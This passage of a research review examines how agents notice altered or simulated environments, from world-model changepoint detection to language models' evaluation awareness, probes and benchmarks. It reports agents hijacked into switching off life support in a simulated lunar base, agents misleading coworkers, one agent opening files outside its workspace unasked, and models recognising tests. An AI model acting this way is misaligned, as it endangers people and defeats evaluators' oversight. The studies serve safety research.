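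In simulated driving tasks, this preserved performance better than the tested alternatives. The rise in surprise under noise came from ordinary training, but the researchers designed the rule for responding to it. The rule treats surprising inputs as faulty, but if how the world works has changed, those inputs may be the best evidence of the change. A forager with this rule might ignore the position readings that reveal extra slips.

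An agent that keeps training after its world is altered can also use prediction error to update its network's weights. Yang (2026) tested this in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, using DreamerV3 on a simulated walker. An unmodified agent recovered to roughly its earlier reward of about 900 after gravity rose by 50%, but its reward stayed near 260 after gravity doubled. Yang attributes the failure to recover to the agent's store of past experience, which still came mostly from the old world.

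The recovery under the milder change is the clearest case here of an agent adjusting without an added detector. But the same learning process runs whether the world has changed or the model is still improving, so recovery doesn't show that the agent represented a change.

Yang's modified agent applies a CUSUM test to the world model's training loss and discards most of its old experience when the test raises an alarm. The test compares each value with a rolling average of recent ones so that slow improvement during training doesn't trigger it, but a gradual alteration might not trigger it either. In three runs, the test raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms beforehand. When the agent instead discarded experience at the known moment of change, its average reward later reached 459, against 256 for the unmodified agent. Under the milder change, discarding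 experience hurt performance, and reward levelled off at about 716.

The loss that Yang monitored exists only while the agent is training. Yang first tried measuring surprise at individual new steps, which is closer to what an acting agent could compute, but found it "too weak and noisy" to trigger the test reliably. The three runs started from the same trained agent, so they don't show how much results would vary between agents.

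In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) built a system to monitor a crane. The system is purely a detector, and a human operates the crane, so there is no agent to test for noticing changes. The system is useful here because it separates two signals that correspond closely to parameter tracking and prediction error. One network estimates properties such as motor strength from recent movements, and another uses such an estimate to predict the next movement.

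During training in simulation, motor strength varied between 50% and 150% of normal. On the real crane, the estimate of the crane's properties was best at detecting familiar alterations, where motors ran at 75% or 50% of normal speed. It was less effective when a motor fell to 25% or stopped, or when something hit the load. Prediction error caught more of these cases, but noise made it much less reliable. When Beddow and colleagues replaced precise motion tracking with ordinary cameras, average precision fell by about 44% for detectors that used only prediction error. AWARE's best score fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

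To make prediction error more sensitive to a weak motor, AWARE gives its predictor the estimate of the crane's properties from normal operation instead of the latest one. With the latest estimate, the predictor could allow for the weak motor, which would reduce the error. DreamerV3 has no such fixed reference in its memory. If it has learned in training to infer motor strength from recent movements, its predictions will adapt to the weak motor, and its surprise may fade while the motor is still weak.

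## Do language-model agents notice that their environment is artificial or altered?

A language model has something close to a fixed record of how its world ought to behave, which DreamerV3 lacks. Developers first train the model to predict human text, which describes how clocks, people and machines normally behave. That text also describes tests, simulations and software glitches. When developers let such a model act through tools, it sometimes writes, without being asked, that its surroundings look fake.

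### What pretraining on text changes

A language-model agent acts through text, and its instructions, actions and their results accumulate in its context, the text the network reads before choosing each action. The context is close to the complete log discussed earlier, at least until it fills up and the software replaces older parts with a summary. The agent can therefore often compare the latest reading with a much earlier one, even though its weights stay fixed.

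Developers train language models on text and also by reinforcement learning, so either kind of training could explain why an agent notices that its environment is artificial or altered. An agent trained on reward alone would have to learn from reward that placeholder names are a sign of a test. A language model could have learned this from text, so its noticing isn't evidence that reward produced the ability.

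Recognising an artificial world is also different from detecting an alteration. Suppose a language model plays the forager. It might recognise at once that a grid with food and a lamp is a toy world, because it trained on descriptions of toy worlds. But no text gives the normal slip rate on this grid, so to detect that the rate had risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the model would have to compare recent moves with earlier ones in its context. Most of the research is about recognising artificial worlds.

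Much of that research has a practical motive, because developers test models before release and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model because it wrote so often about being tested that the results were not reliable.

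### The clues in a simulated lunar base

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar base. The study is mainly about whether messages can talk an agent out of its duty to the crew. For that, Habdank needed a base that agents would treat as real, and the early versions failed. In their routine reports, agents pointed out clues that the base was simulated:

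| Clue | Habdank's correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start because the plant had never run | The plant runs for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Sensor timestamps counted up from zero | Timestamps show realistic calendar dates |
| The crew had placeholder names | The crew have the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift had the same timestamp | Each tool call moves the clock forward slightly |
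| Sensor names and reporting conventions were typical of BioSim, the simulator | The equipment has realistic names |

These clues have little in common, yet they led agents to the same conclusion. This is consistent with a mismatch representation, which would also respond to many kinds of departure from the norm. But idle equipment and placeholder names are well-known marks of unfinished software, so the agents may have been recognising them from text. One agent identified BioSim by name, which suggests that its training data included material about the simulator.

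After the corrections, agents stopped describing the base as a simulation in their reports. Across 672 episodes, they used the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated" in only three reports, and never to claim that the base was simulated. Habdank made the corrections during development and didn't test them one by one, so it is unclear which mattered most.

Habdank cautions that the reports are only one source of evidence. Some models also provide a reasoning trace, which is a record or summary of the text they generate before acting. In the corrected base, xAI's Grok 4.7 used a simulation word in its trace in 54 of 72 episodes before any persuasive message arrived. Grok 4.6 did so in 11 of 140. Among three variants of OpenAI's GPT-6, the share ranged from 3% to 34%. Neither the instructions nor the tool results contained these words. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 provided no traces,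 so it is unknown whether their reasoning mentioned a simulation.

Habdank had no real base for comparison, so Grok 4.7's high rate doesn't show that it can tell a simulated base from a real one. If the model would write "simulation" just as often in a real control room, the word would carry no information about whether its setting was real. In 52 of the 54 episodes, the word first appeared during the first shift, so using it may be part of how this model approaches any such task.

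False alarms of this kind do occur. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report about agents acting on the real internet. These agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

### Noticing the clock or suspecting a test

Taraz and colleagues distinguished two meanings of "simulation awareness." They simulated a company's chat workspace, in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees, and used language models to search the agents' reasoning for signs of awareness. The search covered 350 agents from seven models, in 70 runs of five agents each.

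The search picked out 3,768 sentences that looked like signs of awareness, but only 38% of them treated the world as constructed. Many of the others were accurate self-descriptions, such as an agent noting that it runs only when a message arrives.

Of the agents, 90 (26%) suspected that someone had made up the situation, the people or the data. Another 38 (11%) noted only that the environment was simulated, mostly in remarks about the clock, which moved forward with each tool call. One agent worked out that checking for messages took about five seconds, so four minutes allowed about 48 checks. That agent measured how its world works and used the figure to plan, which is close to parameter tracking. Agents that suspected a test designer had invented their colleagues were instead judging what kind of world they were in.

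The results depended heavily on the model. Of the 90 agents that suspected a constructed situation, 71 ran on two DeepSeek models, and of the 38 that noted only a simulated environment, 30 ran on GLM models. All seven models worked in the same workspace, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves or from how much of their reasoning they write out.

Suspecting a test might also make an agent worse at investigating an alteration, because an agent that can attribute any anomaly to the test's design has less reason to look into it. Several agents dismissed odd details as the work of whoever wrote the scenario, and one called an odd message author "a quirk of this simulation".

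### What does reinforcement learning add?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. Training may have made the model better at recognising tests, or more likely to write down what it already recognised.

Heidari and colleagues looked for both effects in two Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish copies from several stages of training. The base model has trained only on text. Developers then train it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally, partly by reinforcement learning, to reason at length. At each stage, another language model judged whether 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty test showed any awareness of being tested:

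| Stage | Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Larger model (32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Comparisons | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models, before they had received any reward. It did better after the models had trained on example answers, and about as well after later training. In the larger model, the last stage of training increased how often the model wrote about being tested, while the probe's direction hardly changed. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly affects what a model writes. However, the smaller model showed no clear rise, and almost all the positive answers were only "weak or ambiguous" signs of awareness.

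Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a test, but that doesn't explain all the differences between models. Habdank found that Grok 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as Grok 4.6, but also used simulation words about ten times as often per 10,000 characters (0.97 against 0.10). The two versions may differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

Another possible cause is that the tasks used in reinforcement learning are themselves artificial. A model might get more reward by working out what a grader is checking. But if every training task is a test, a model that assumes everything is a test will get as much reward as one that can tell tests from real use. Such training could therefore increase false alarms as well as correct detections.

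### What do the probes read?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, because asking a model whether it is being tested gives it the idea. They recorded the activations for questions such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, once with the answer "yes" filled in and once with "no". They averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activations lay along it.

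This probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use) with an AUROC of 0.816. A probe trained on other data reached 0.829. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and the number of special characters scored 0.598. The most informative comparison was a probe trained on "yes" and "no" answers without the context about testing, which still scored 0.682. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset they used to calculate them.

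The probe might still be responding to how prompts look. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on a smaller Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as deployment. She then had real users' requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and these probes classified 94.5% of them as tests. When she made requests more formal without changing their layout, the probes classified almost none of them as tests, so they were responding to format, not tone.

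Layout can be real evidence of a test, since a person shown a four-option question would probably also guess that it came from one. But a signal that depends on layout would miss tests that look like ordinary conversations, and Devbunova's probe missed all of these.

She then trained a probe on data that included both tests and deployment prompts in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all of the conversational test prompts. That perfect score is suspicious, because each of these prompts was the opening turn of a dialogue from a test collection, which gives little sign of a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the collection instead.

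Heidari and colleagues reduced the format problem by training their probe on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated real user prompts from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they studied. The user prompts and test questions still differ in more than their purpose, so format could have affected this score too.

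The probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would write about being tested. Across all models and layers, the correlation was never stronger than 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted it at least as well.

Editing the activations had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues pushed them towards the "evaluator" side, which raised the average awareness score in the edited models by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but adding a direction built from the phrase "AI evaluator" may simply make a model write about evaluators. The result doesn't show that the model normally uses this information to decide how to act.

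### Does noticing change what agents do?

In an early episode of the lunar-base study, an agent opened files outside its workspace without being asked, found the persuasive message labelled as test material, and refused to follow it. The agent clearly acted on unexpected content, but this is a single episode, and the agent did not have to infer that the message was a test because it was labelled as one.

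Other evidence suggests that suspicion has little effect. Taraz and colleagues gave some of their agents a private reason to prefer one task over another, then checked whether those agents misled the other agents they worked with about that reason. Of the agents that suspected the situation was constructed, 83% misled their coworkers, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness. Most of that gap reflects which models were in each group. Among agents running one DeepSeek model, 11 of the 15 suspicious agents and 4 of the 5 others misled their coworkers. These results rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

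Habdank compared two sets of six Grok 4.7 episodes with the same persuasive message. In five episodes of each set, the agent had mentioned a simulation beforehand. All six agents switched off life support when the instructions presented the message as coming from a trusted source, but none did when the instructions presented it as coming from a peer. Mentioning a simulation therefore can't explain the difference. It might still have some effect, but too few episodes lacked a mention to allow a comparison.

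Agents do respond to more ordinary inconsistencies. Taraz et al. found that in 60 of 82 runs, at least one agent came to doubt a colleague's statement. About half of the 187 doubts were about whether a colleague had misrepresented what someone said or agreed earlier, which an agent can check against its log. Agents voiced 62% of their doubts publicly. A third of the doubts came from an agent instructed to press colleagues for their reasons, so not all of them were spontaneous. A language model identified the doubts, and nobody checked whether they were correct.

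The agent did not notice a fault in the workspace itself. In some runs, the calendar tool wrongly returned an empty day for an employee who was free for only one hour. His agent believed he was free all day and proposed a meeting at a time when he was busy. An empty calendar looks normal, so the agent had little reason to doubt it.

### When agents are told to look

Tests that ask about anomalies don't measure whether a model notices them unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives a model a transcript and asks up to 20 closed questions about whether it came from an evaluation. Seventeen ask this directly, and three ask about signs of it, such as whether the conversation seems natural. The score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

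*WorldAuditBench*, which plants defects in 3D scenes, gives agents more help. They know that something is wrong and roughly what kind of defect to look for. Even so, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, found only 42.3% of the defects, while people given the same information found 83.4%. Jiang and colleagues report large differences between kinds of defect:

| Kind of defect | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
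| Objects that don't fit the setting or their function | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| Static objects that defy physics, such as a floating chair | 59.3% | 89.8% |
| Objects that change with the viewpoint | 45.1% | 76.3% |
| Wrong responses to contact, such as a fence one can walk through | 29.3% | 81.3% |
| Objects that change over time | 12.5% | 78.1% |

The agent did best on defects that often show in a single view and conflict with general knowledge. These are similar to the placeholder names and idle equipment in the lunar base. It did worst when it had to compare the scene with how it had looked earlier, which detecting an alteration usually requires. Knowing from text what the world is normally like seems to help much less with this comparison.

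Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's benefit from extra help came from the hint about the type of defect. Removing the worked example but keeping the hint lowered its success rate by only about two percentage points. Every scene contained at least one defect, so the benchmark doesn't show how often agents would report defects in a normal scene.
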